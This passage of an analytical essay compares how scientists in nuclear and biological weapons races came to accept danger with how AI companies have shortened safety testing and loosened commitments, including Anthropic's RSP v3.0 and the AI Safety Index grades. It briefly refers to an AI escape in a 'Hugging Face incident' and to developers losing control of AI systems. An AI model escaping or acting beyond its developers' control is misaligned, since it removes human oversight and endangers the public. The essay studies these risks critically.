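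Normalization of deviance is the best-supported explanation of how capable people come to accept a serious danger. The evidence includes two disasters, detailed records and experiments on near misses. The process requires only a known fault, pressure to continue and a run of good luck, so it can happen without any belief in destiny. Talk of inevitability could still speed it up by making "stop until we understand this" sound unrealistic, so that staff discuss how to proceed rather than whether to. If the process is at work in AI companies, we should see their limits loosen after each release that ends without disaster, even where leaders never mention destiny.

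## What scientists in earlier technology races wrote about necessity

The scientists who built nuclear and biological weapons resemble today's AI developers more closely than the students in psychology experiments do. These scientists worked for years on weapons they knew could kill enormous numbers of people, often because they thought an enemy would build them first. Many later explained themselves in memoirs, essays and sworn testimony. Some of their letters and reports from the time survive, so historians can compare what they wrote before a decision with what they said about it afterwards.

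### Comparing memories with documents

Memoirs are a poor guide to whether people believed a weapon was necessary before they chose to build it or only afterwards. The order matters because a belief they already held may have caused the choice, while one they formed later is more likely to be an excuse.

In October 1949, government advisers were debating whether the United States should try to build a hydrogen bomb, which they expected to be hundreds of times as powerful as an atomic bomb. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) quotes a letter of 21 October in which Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, wrote that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon" because "We have always known it had to be done". Nine days later he signed a statement that nobody should ever produce one. In 1954, at a hearing on whether he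 was a security risk, he testified that this had not been "an unqualified and permanent opposition". According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, a lawyer then read him the sentence he had signed, and he conceded that it opposed the whole programme.

Galison and Bernstein found that most of the leading physicists changed their minds, some several times. Enrico Fermi recommended work on the Super in 1944, opposed it in 1945, supported it in 1947, called it evil in 1949 and later helped to build it. Galison and Bernstein argue that historians who relied too heavily on the 1954 hearing turned this into a story about two fixed camps.

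Edward Teller, the physicist who pressed hardest for the hydrogen bomb, never wavered in public, but it is uncertain when his motive, fear of the Soviet Union, took hold. Gorelik (2020), in *"Different minds" in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story*, quotes him as saying that he had every reason to distrust the Soviets "by 1940". *Where Physics and Politics Meet*, a Washington Examiner review of his memoirs, dates the change to 1943, when he read Arthur Koestler's novel *Darkness at Noon*. Teller and Fermi first discussed a hydrogen bomb early in 1942, so his fear of the Soviet Union came before his interest in the bomb only if the earlier date is right.

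### The German bomb that did not exist

The atomic bomb project is the best test of whether people do dangerous work because they believe it is necessary, since the stated reason for the project disappeared while the work was still going on.

The fear of a German bomb came before the American bomb project. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Early in 1939 he asked colleagues not to publish results that German physicists could use, but a French team published anyway. That summer he helped write the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that nuclear bombs might be possible. America had no bomb project at the time, so the warning cannot have been an excuse for one. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, wrote in a passage that The Independent quotes, "My fear was that someone would put the idea into practice."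 He added that it did not occur to him that he would do it himself.

The fear that Germany would build a bomb first was reasonable but wrong. By 1942 Germany had mostly given up on one, largely for practical reasons, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The Americans did not know this. Glenn Seaborg, a chemist on the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, told the Academy of Achievement about a "most terrifying period when we thought we were losing the race with Adolf Hitler". In late 1944, Allied investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Germany surrendered in May 1945, ten weeks before the first test, Trinity.

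*Rotblat Account*, an extract from Rotblat's essay "Leaving the Bomb Project", describes a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the project's head, said that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year, Rotblat learned that Germany had abandoned its own project, which meant that anyone working only to beat Hitler no longer had a reason to continue. He asked to go home and sailed on Christmas Eve. He seems to have been the only scientist who left on those grounds. Security officers forbade him to tell anyone why, so his colleagues could not learn from his reasoning.

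Rotblat published the essay four decades later and admitted he did not remember Groves's exact words. The story is easier to believe because Groves testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy almost from the day he took charge. But Underwood (2013), in *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive*, reports that Rotblat's papers contradict some other parts of his account. Another version, quoted in the book *Joseph Rotblat*, suggests that even he worked for months on a project he doubted. In it, he said he had seen from the beginning that his presence was not really justified, but had stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut.

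Rotblat asked colleagues why they had stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral doubts and were happy to let other people decide how to use their work.

Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos as a young physicist, told the BBC in 1981 that he had joined the project because of the danger from Germany, and that when Germany was defeated "not the singlest thought came to my mind" that he should reconsider. He called this failure to reconsider immoral. In an earlier talk, *Los Alamos From Below*, he described how people start for a good reason, enjoy the hard work and stop thinking. He remembered that after the Trinity test, while everyone else was celebrating, the physicist Robert Wilson sat moping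 about the terrible thing they had made.

As the war in Europe was ending, Wilson called a meeting at Los Alamos to get his colleagues to think about what the bomb would do to civilization. By his account, Oppenheimer discouraged him at first, but then came and won the audience over. Oppenheimer argued that the world had to know about the bomb before it set up the United Nations, because otherwise governments would plan the peace in ignorance and the next war would be nuclear. This convinced Wilson, and he went back to work. Decades later he said he could not understand why he had not left when Germany was defeated, except that the idea "simply was not in the air". People who attended the meeting remembered its date and turnout differently, so the details are doubtful.

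New reasons for the bomb replaced the German one. Some scientists stressed the war with Japan, and Oppenheimer stressed the future peace. By July 1945 there was also a diplomatic deadline. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) notes that if the test had slipped, President Truman would have begun negotiations at Potsdam without knowing whether he had a nuclear weapon. Each of these may have been a good reason, but the project sped up in late 1944, when anyone who had taken the original reason literally would have expected it to slow down.

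Some scientists did reconsider, especially in Chicago, where much of the work was already finished. Szilard organized a petition there in July 1945, and about 70 people signed it. They told Truman that the danger of a German atomic attack had passed and asked him not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had refused publicly stated terms of surrender. Few of their colleagues at Los Alamos protested, perhaps partly because they were busy preparing the test.

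Oppenheimer later gave the best-known description of this state of mind. "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it," he testified in 1954 (*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, ed. Polenberg, 2002). He added that people argue about what to do with an invention only after it works, as they had with the atomic bomb. The remark suited his defense, because his accusers said he had obstructed the hydrogen bomb and he was explaining why he stopped opposing it once somebody found a good design.

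However, a 1945 talk that Galison and Bernstein quote supports Oppenheimer. Less than two months after the bombing of Nagasaki, Norris Bradbury, Oppenheimer's successor at Los Alamos, told the laboratory's leaders that another test like Trinity "might even be FUN". He also said that scientists could not avoid the responsibility of knowing whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible. Bradbury mixed duty and pleasure in the talk, and it is hard to tell which came first.

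### The chance of setting the air on fire

While they were still afraid of Hitler, some of the same physicists considered whether their bomb might destroy the world. At first, Teller's rough calculations suggested that a hydrogen bomb might ignite light elements in the earth's crust. Others worried about nitrogen in the air and hydrogen in the oceans. Better calculations in the summer of 1942 were reassuring, and the physicists wrote up the argument about air in a report in 1946. It has four steps:

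1. The explosion heats a region of air until nitrogen nuclei collide hard enough to fuse.
2. Fusion releases energy, which heats the surrounding air.
3. The hot air also loses energy, mostly as radiation.
4. The fire can spread only if fusion releases energy faster than the air loses it.

In their report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller assumed that nitrogen fused far more easily than they thought likely. Even then, they calculated that the energy losses would always exceed the gains. They still recommended more work, because their argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. They wrote the report more than a year after Trinity, so it doesn't establish exactly how much the physicists knew before the test.

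Arthur Compton, who led the project's work in Chicago, said he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the world had been "more than approximately three in one million", according to the novelist Pearl Buck, as quoted by Inside Science. Her 1959 article made the figure public. People often repeat this limit as the physicists' estimate, but Buck added that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the limit as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

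Probably nobody calculated such a probability. The physicist Hans Bethe, who led theoretical work at Los Alamos, wrote in 1976 that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" but impossible. Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, also cannot see how any meaningful calculation could have produced the figure, but he points out that Compton seems never to have corrected Buck. The report compares rates of energy gain and loss to determine whether air can burn, so a probability could only describe the chance that the physicists had made a mistake.

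Soon after the war, Bethe was less certain than he later became. He told senators that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", according to Time. In a Bulletin article, Bethe (1946) called public concern about the question "very well taken". He was right about the physics, but his later certainty didn't account for the chance of error, and weapons designers did make serious errors. In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb that its designers expected to release four to six megatons, but it released about fourteen, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation*. They had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. The fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

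With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, Compton's limit of a three-in-a-million chance still meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations. He and a few colleagues set that limit in secret, and the people at risk had no say.

Yet Compton was willing in principle to lose the race. Buck quotes him as saying that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. This is more believable because he wrote in a September 1945 letter, on behalf of the government's scientific advisers, that they would prefer defeat in war to a victory won by using hydrogen bombs. But he and Oppenheimer kept working while others did the calculations, as Nautilus describes. The results favored continuing, so nobody can know whether they would have stopped.

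### The argument over the hydrogen bomb

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, earlier than most American officials had expected. Teller and the Berkeley physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez called for an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American programme, asked its scientific advisers for their view.

On 30 October the General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, advised against an all-out effort to develop the hydrogen bomb. None of the eight members present supported such an effort, although they thought it had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years.

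Six members wanted the United States to renounce the bomb unconditionally. They wrote that it might become "a weapon of genocide", and that the danger to humanity outweighed any military advantage. Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted a joint pledge with other countries. They thought American instruments would probably detect a foreign test even without inspectors.

Both groups had an answer for people who said that the Soviets would build the weapon anyway. They thought the United States could accept being second, because it had a large stock of atomic bombs. Those bombs could already destroy an attacker's cities, so neither proposal depended on trusting Stalin.

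Teller had rejected this kind of restraint more than four years before Truman's decision. "If the development is possible, it is out of our powers to prevent it," he wrote to Fermi on 31 October 1945. He believed this and kept saying it. A London Review of Books reviewer of his memoirs found that he regretted nothing about his career except the obstacles others had put in his way. But Teller had spent almost the whole last year of the war working only on the hydrogen bomb, while the Soviet Union was still an ally, so his fascination with the problem was at least as old as his argument that the country had to solve it.

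The next sentence of Teller's letter is less well known: "All that we can do is to retard its completion by some years." He thought this was a reason not to bother, but a delay of some years is a large concession from someone arguing that restraint is pointless.

Galison and Bernstein found three different ideas behind the claim that the hydrogen bomb "had to be built". The abstract idea was that science moves forward whatever anyone wants, so somebody would eventually make the bomb. The political idea was that scientists owed it to the public to develop weapons and let elected leaders decide what to do with them. The competitive idea was that hostility between the United States and the Soviet Union made the bomb inevitable, so America had to have it first. Albert Einstein and others replied that scientists had a special duty to refuse, because nobody could build such weapons without them.

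People who believed a weapon was inevitable could still advise against it. Rabi opposed the bomb, even though David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, recorded in his diary that Rabi expected the decision to go ahead whatever the committee wrote.

On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would go ahead. According to an official who was present when he decided, Truman asked whether the Russians could build one, was told they could, and said that in that case there was no choice. But whether America had a choice also depended on what the Soviets would do if it held back, and on whether coming second would be a disaster.

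In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design for the hydrogen bomb that worked. Resistance then faded, and Fermi, Rabi and Bethe all worked on the bomb at least part time. Bethe had always said he might join if the Soviets seemed likely to succeed, but Oppenheimer's "technically sweet" remark explains the timing better. The new design turned an awkward and possibly hopeless project into an elegant one, though it didn't change the moral case against the weapon.

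Herbert York disagreed with Teller. He was criticizing a race he had helped to run as the first director of the Livermore laboratory, which the government founded partly because of Teller's lobbying. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, an article on the newly declassified report, York judged that the advisers had been basically correct. In his 1976 book, *The Advisors*, he considered what would have happened if Truman had listened to them, and concluded that the country would have been about as safe.

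The dates partly support his conclusion. The Soviets tested a bomb with some fusion fuel in August 1953 but did not test one comparable to the American design until November 1955. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990) therefore puts their lag at three years, not the often-quoted ten months. If the United States had waited for the 1953 test and then taken the same two years and nine months that it took from Truman's announcement to the first full-scale explosion, it would have had the weapon in May 1956, six months after the Soviets. In the meantime it would have had hundreds of atomic bombs, including a type that exploded with the force of 500,000 tons of TNT in a 1952 test.

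Whether the Americans could have caught up that fast depends on how hard the invention was. Bethe thought it was a largely accidental discovery, of a kind nobody can plan. Teller said that it was not particularly difficult and that Los Alamos could have managed it by 1947 if it had tried. If so, America could have waited and caught up quickly, which weakens Teller's case for urgency. If Bethe was right, catching up might have taken many years, but the Soviets might also have needed many years to find the idea.

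The debate is unusually useful for separating the effects of belief from those of money. Galison and Bernstein found that it was insulated from large industrial interests and that the original push came from scientists, not from arms companies or the military. Well-informed physicists with little to gain financially still split bitterly. There was some self-interest, since Lawrence wanted his laboratory to build a large reactor to make fuel for the bomb. But even without investors, convictions about the Soviets, morality and science were enough to create strong pressure for a race.

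### What the Soviets would have done

Andrei Sakharov, the leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later a dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, thought Teller had been right. He wrote in 1989 that Stalin and his circle already understood the weapon's potential and would never have given it up. In his view, they would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a sign of "stupidity or weakness", and would have tried to exploit it in either case.

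Sakharov's testimony is the strongest for the inevitability claim in any of these cases. He knew the Soviet system from inside and had no reason to flatter Teller, whom he opposed over missile defense in the 1980s. The dates also support him, since the Soviet government stepped up its hydrogen bomb work in June 1948, 19 months before Truman's announcement. Alvarez recalled Oppenheimer telling him over lunch in October 1949 that the Soviets would not build the bomb if America did not. If Oppenheimer said this, he was almost certainly wrong.

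However, the Soviets sped up partly because of a mistake. In the spring of 1948 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave them a detailed report on American ideas for the weapon. According to Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, Soviet leaders took the detail as proof of an intensive American effort. No such effort existed. Teller later counted only three senior physicists on the American project between 1947 and 1949, working for eleven months in total with two or three helpers.

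Lawrence and Alvarez made a similar mistake about the Soviets. In October 1949 they told a senator that the Soviets might be ahead, partly because the physicist Pyotr Kapitza was a leading authority on light elements. Soviet work was under way, but Kapitza had fallen out with the head of the project years earlier and had no part in it. Both countries were reacting to threats that they had largely imagined but that later became real.

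We can't tell whether Stalin would have waited if he had known how little the Americans were doing. Sakharov thought not, which seems likely given how Stalin treated other weapons. But Sakharov was writing four decades later, and in 1948 he was a 27-year-old physicist whom Stalin did not consult. His view also excuses his own work. Gorelik notes that Sakharov, looking back on how he had identified with Stalin's aims, admitted to "creating an illusory world to justify myself".

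York and the committee argued that America would be safe even if the Soviets went ahead, so Sakharov's view of Stalin does not refute them, even if it was right. Nor does it mean that the date of the Soviet bomb was fixed. In March 1949 Lavrenti Beria, the police chief who ran the Soviet project, refused to let Sakharov's group see the intelligence reports. Gorelik thinks Sakharov was by then well prepared to understand an idea in Fuchs's report that others had missed. If so, Beria's obsession with secrecy may have delayed the bomb by years.

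Sakharov was less free to refuse his work than an AI researcher is. According to his memoirs, quoted in *Cold War. Hydrogen Bomb*, he turned down weapons work in 1946 and 1947, but in 1948 he "was no longer given a choice". He still came to believe in the work. Like his American counterparts, he pointed to the danger of the other side having a monopoly, according to Physics Today. In a passage that the Luxembourg Forum dates to 1955, he described an "inner conviction that this work was necessary". He was thinking of what a poor and hungry country had sacrificed for it, including the lives of forced laborers, and wanted to work so that those sacrifices "would not have been in vain". This resembles escalation of commitment, although the suffering that motivated him to continue was other people's.

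Sakharov's doubts grew after the 1955 test, even though the bomb worked. *Sakharov's turning point* (Wellerstein, 2014) describes how he came to see the test as a transforming experience. The shock wave killed a soldier and a two-year-old girl far from the explosion. At the banquet afterwards, Sakharov proposed a toast that such bombs should never explode over cities. The marshal in charge replied with a crude joke, which Sakharov understood to mean that the inventors would have no say in how the military used their weapon. He campaigned against nuclear tests in the following years, but he did not leave weapons work until the authorities removed him in 1968.

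### A race against an abandoned programme

Soviet biologists spent almost two decades competing with an American biological weapons programme that no longer existed. President Nixon ended that programme in 1969, and in 1972 both countries signed a treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat.

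Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of the Soviet germ weapons agency Biopreparat, wrote in his 1999 memoir *Biohazard* that he and his colleagues believed the Americans had lied and were still making germ weapons in secret. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections that could have corrected them. They also knew that their own government was cheating, which presumably made it easier to believe that the Americans were too.

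They accepted serious risks. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the programme continued. In December 1991 Alibek visited American sites during an exchange of inspections and found abandoned buildings and medical research where he had expected weapons. He resigned soon after he returned and moved to the United States the next year.

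Alibek is a single witness, and he later worked in the American biodefense industry, which gained from fear of such weapons. The Russian government admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, but what the programme's leaders believed is much less certain. A government that wanted the weapons anyway had an obvious reason to tell its scientists that the enemy already had them. The case is therefore better evidence that belief in a rival can keep staff working than that such a belief started the programme.

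His change of mind is the clearest case here of someone giving up when the facts changed, but it took a visit in person, after years of American denials had achieved nothing.

### A pause by scientists who expected to continue

Biologists working openly took a different course at the same time. In the early 1970s they learned to cut pieces of DNA from one organism and join them to the DNA of another, a technique called recombinant DNA. It could lead to new medicines and much new knowledge, but some biologists feared that it might also produce bacteria that spread cancer genes or resisted antibiotics.

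In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments. They admitted that the risks were potential, not demonstrated, and that the pause would delay valuable research. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied, although many were competing to publish first.

About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to end the pause and match precautions to risk. Researchers could do safer experiments in ordinary laboratories, but riskier ones needed sealed facilities or bacteria too weak to survive outside, and the most dangerous had to wait. The US government issued similar rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as evidence of safety built up.

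None of the organizers thought they could stop the technology, and few wanted to. They saw its expected arrival as a reason to prepare. This is direct evidence that people can believe a technology is inevitable without rushing, at least when they believe their colleagues will also wait.

The pause was easier than most other cases of restraint. It lasted only months and covered only some experiments. Most researchers relied on public grants, so an agency could enforce the rules by withholding money. Genentech, the first major company in the field, was not founded until 1976. Berg wrote much later that scientists with commercial interests would find the pause harder to repeat.

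The pause also did not affect scientists working in secret. Soviet biologists attended Asilomar while their government was setting up Biopreparat, which was meant partly to use the same techniques for weapons.

### How far these cases apply to AI companies

| Case | Belief | Was it true? | Risk accepted | When the reason lapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American atomic bomb | Germany might get there first | Plausible in 1939, false by about 1942 | Mass killing, and a tiny chance of error about burning air | Work sped up and one scientist left |
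| American hydrogen bomb | The Soviets would build it regardless | Probably | A weapon with no limit on its size | It never lapsed, and most opponents joined after 1951 |
| Soviet hydrogen bomb | America was making an intensive effort | False in 1948, true from 1950 | The same weapon, and deaths in testing | The belief came true before anyone corrected it |
| Soviet biological weapons | America had kept a secret programme | False | Leaks of deadly germs | Alibek resigned after seeing the evidence |
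| Recombinant DNA | The technology was coming | True | Little during the pause | Scientists resumed under safety rules |

In three of these five cases, people raced against an effort that had ended or had hardly begun. This is a reason for caution about any claim that a rival is close behind. But the cases can't show how often such claims are wrong, because historians pay more attention to dramatic mistakes and the same few physicists appear in two of the cases.

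Secrecy was a large part of the problem. American physicists could not visit German laboratories, and Soviet leaders had to guess at American plans from a spy's report. AI companies release products, publish some of their research and hire one another's staff, so they should be less likely to race against a rival that does not exist. They can still misjudge unreleased models or a foreign government's intentions.

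Governments also had powers that companies lack. Soviet officials could order Sakharov to work on the bomb, and American officials could stop Rotblat from explaining why he left. Jacob Coxon, by contrast, left Anthropic and told the public why. But AI companies, unlike weapons laboratories, have to earn revenue and satisfy shareholders, so they may keep going for financial reasons even after their leaders stop believing that a rival is about to win.

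The greatest difference is how the harm would happen. A nuclear weapon could do what its makers feared most only if somebody ordered an attack, and no government has used a hydrogen bomb in war. Disaster could therefore still be prevented after the weapon was built. If developers lose control of an AI system, the harm could begin without an order. The closest parallels are the calculation about igniting the atmosphere and the leak at Sverdlovsk, because in both cases the people doing the work could cause a disaster that nobody intended.

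## Whether AI companies' claims go with weaker safety practice

Historians of the hydrogen bomb can compare private letters with later testimony, but AI companies' internal messages are mostly secret, apart from those that came out in the Musk trial. Anyone who wants to know whether their leaders' beliefs weaken safety work has to rely on news reports, published policies and people who have left. Researchers can use this evidence in three ways:

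- **Follow one company over time.** This can show that its tests got shorter or its promises weaker. It cannot show why, because rivals, revenue and the models themselves were changing too.
- **Compare companies with each other.** At any one time they face much the same market, which removes some of the effect of competition. But they also differ in wealth, age and nationality, and there are very few of them.
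- **Look for the stated reason.** Only a document or a witness can connect a belief to a particular decision. However, people sometimes give a respectable reason for something they did for money.

### Shorter tests and late reports

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles speech and images as well as text, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The launch was OpenAI's first big chance to use its new procedure for checking whether a model could help cause a catastrophe. According to a Washington Post story reprinted in the Sun Journal, testers squeezed this work into a single week despite complaints from employees. "We basically failed at the process," said one person familiar with it. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

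A member of the testing team gave a milder account. He said that a week was enough to finish the tests, and that he had agreed a fallback plan with OpenAI's leaders in April. If the tests turned up anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version that the team had already checked. This was a real precaution, but a bad result would not have delayed the launch. OpenAI denied cutting corners and promised to allow more time in future.

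Eleven months later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a tester who thought the company should have been more cautious. The Financial Times's sources said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI had also promised to test how much specially trained versions of its models could help someone make, for example, a biological weapon, but it had reportedly done this only with older and weaker models. The company replied that automation had made testing faster. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

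Outside evaluators also had little time. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, got an earlier version of GPT-4.5 a week before OpenAI released the model in February 2025.

Comparing six months with a few days probably exaggerates the change, because automated tests can do in hours what once took people weeks. But automation does not explain why OpenAI's own testers thought they had too little time, or why the company skipped tests it had promised. The reports are good evidence that OpenAI reduced its safety margin.

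They are much weaker evidence that belief caused the shorter tests. Altman was already calling AI unstoppable in 2015, and OpenAI set out its mission in its 2018 Charter. Under Altman, OpenAI then spent six months testing GPT-4, starting in 2022, before the rush that followed ChatGPT. Since the company's belief stayed the same while its testing got shorter, belief cannot by itself explain the change, and competition is the better explanation. Belief may still have made OpenAI react more strongly to its competitors than an ordinary software company would have.

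Tests completed before public release can also come too late to prevent an accident inside the company, such as the escape that led to the Hugging Face incident. Expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) noted that, by OpenAI's own account, outsiders finished testing its model only after employees had been using it widely for some time.

OpenAI has also been accused of breaking its own rules. In February 2026, safety experts said it had released GPT-5.3-Codex without required safeguards against a model acting on aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI answered that the rule covered only models that could also work independently for long periods. Its written rules partly support this reading, because they list the requirement under long-range autonomy. But Fortune (2026) observed in July that the models in the Hugging Face incident, which reportedly worked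 by themselves for days, would seem to meet that standard. The dispute shows that an ambiguous rule leaves the company that wrote it a lot of room for interpretation, but it does not show what OpenAI's leaders were thinking when they applied the rule.

Google and xAI have published safety information late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a safety report some weeks later, saying that the first version was experimental. xAI released Grok 4 that July without a report and published one in August. A company may test a model properly and be slow to write up the results, so a late report alone is weak evidence of poor safety practice. There is stronger evidence in xAI's case, because one of the Index's reviewers found "gaping holes" in its tests, including no data on whether its models could do AI research. xAI entered the field late and had a lot of catching up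 to do, which could explain its haste whatever Musk believes.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the rules it sets itself for models with dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced that the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The full text of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets these conditions:

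- OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the other developer has done this.
- It must judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support this claim.

The reasoning is sound for some dangers. If a rival's model will already explain to anyone how to make a pathogen, ChatGPT's refusal to do so protects few people. The reasoning is much less convincing for accidents that a model might cause by itself, because a second uncontrolled model adds another chance of disaster.

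The last condition also allows weak safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 90% of attempts to misuse a model and a careless rival's stop 20%. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stopped 21% and still be more protective than the rival. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI's leaders make the final decision on whether the company has met it.

However, the clause requires a confirmed event, not a forecast. A company would write a rule like this if it were responding to facts about its rivals rather than to a general belief that somebody will always go ahead. OpenAI most likely feared that a competitor's release would leave it with burdensome restrictions that protected nobody. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements, describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of the company's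 approach.

Anthropic went further in February 2026 with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will argue for the industry-wide measures but says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, had said that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up (quoted in PC Gamer).

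The difference between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it promises to do itself is largest for AI that could dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic recommends that every developer of such a system be able to make a strong case that even the most powerful governments could not steal it and that it has no dangerous goals. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, complete records of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behavior and public reports that an outside expert reviews. These promises are substantial, but Anthropic could keep them all and still train such a system without meeting its own recommendations.

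It still promises to delay if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, or if it has strong evidence that *every* competitor with a comparable model can show it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Neither promise applies when several companies are close together and one of them is careless, as seems to be the case now.

Anthropic's stated reason was competition. It described a collective action problem and wrote that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that Anthropic, in a statement to Business Insider, cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

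Anthropic's policy change is the best documentary evidence that an inevitability claim has weakened a safety promise. Its argument for the change is close to the one in Amodei's essay of a month earlier. Anthropic admitted that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", though it looked "likely enough that we want to prepare for it". It therefore changed its policy because of a prediction, whereas OpenAI's clause applies only after an actual release by a rival. However, Anthropic had no example to learn from, because no leading company had paused alone.

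When Anthropic's leaders made the original promise in 2023, they probably already expected their rivals to press on. Since then the promise had become much harder to keep, because the models were approaching abilities that would require very demanding security, and the regulation that might have bound every company had not come. Competition therefore explains the timing of the change better than that belief does, though the belief helps to explain why the leaders could regard the change as responsible. Money alone is a poor explanation, because in the same week Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract.

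The revision also added some checks. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and hire an outsider about once a year to review whether it has followed its own procedures. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the revision the policy's most significant update so far. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many people who follow Anthropic closely think the company broke its word. He thinks blaming competitive pressure is oversimplified but not wrong.

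Anthropic had loosened its policy before, giving reasons that are open to dispute but don't mention rivals or a race. In October 2024 it extended the maximum interval between full evaluations from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. In May 2025 it excluded more kinds of malicious insider from the threats its security had to withstand, saying they hardly affected the risks in question.

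The Index's reviewers found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause. They warned of a race to the bottom if each company's standards depend on everyone else's. That could happen, because the least careful company would release the others from their promises. But a conditional promise can support restraint, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, if companies can see what their rivals are doing and believe those rivals might hold back.

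### What the grades can show

For the July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Index*, seven experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June. The table shows the results next to a rough judgment of how strongly each company's leaders talk about AI as destiny or a historic mission.

| Company | Overall grade and score | Existential safety | Leaders' language |
|---|---|---|---|
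| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | D+ | Strong |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | D+ | Strong |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | D | Fairly strong |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | F | Strong, though critical of rivals' claims |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | Too little evidence |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | Some |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | Strong, often as a warning |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | Too little evidence |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | Rejects it |

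At first sight, the grades are the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. The best grades went to companies whose leaders talk about AI in historic terms, and Mistral, whose head dismisses talk of AGI as religion, came last.

But even if language had nothing to do with safety, Mistral would have had a one in nine chance of coming last. Language also does little to predict the other companies' scores, since those with strong language scored from 0.65 to 2.66, which is most of the range. With only nine companies, even a correlation of 0.6 would not be statistically significant by the usual standard. The companies also aren't independent cases, since xAI and Anthropic both have founders who came from OpenAI.

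The grades also partly measure what companies say. One indicator is whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, so a chief executive can raise the company's grade by warning of extinction. Mistral loses marks for playing these risks down. This is reasonable in an assessment of openness about danger, but it makes the Index a poor tool for testing whether companies that use grand language also act carefully.

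Differences in nationality and business model further complicate the comparison. Chinese government rules cover some of what American companies address through voluntary policies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports Mistral's view that the Index penalizes companies that publish their models for others to adapt. The article also notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The reviewers mostly had to judge companies by what the companies chose to disclose.

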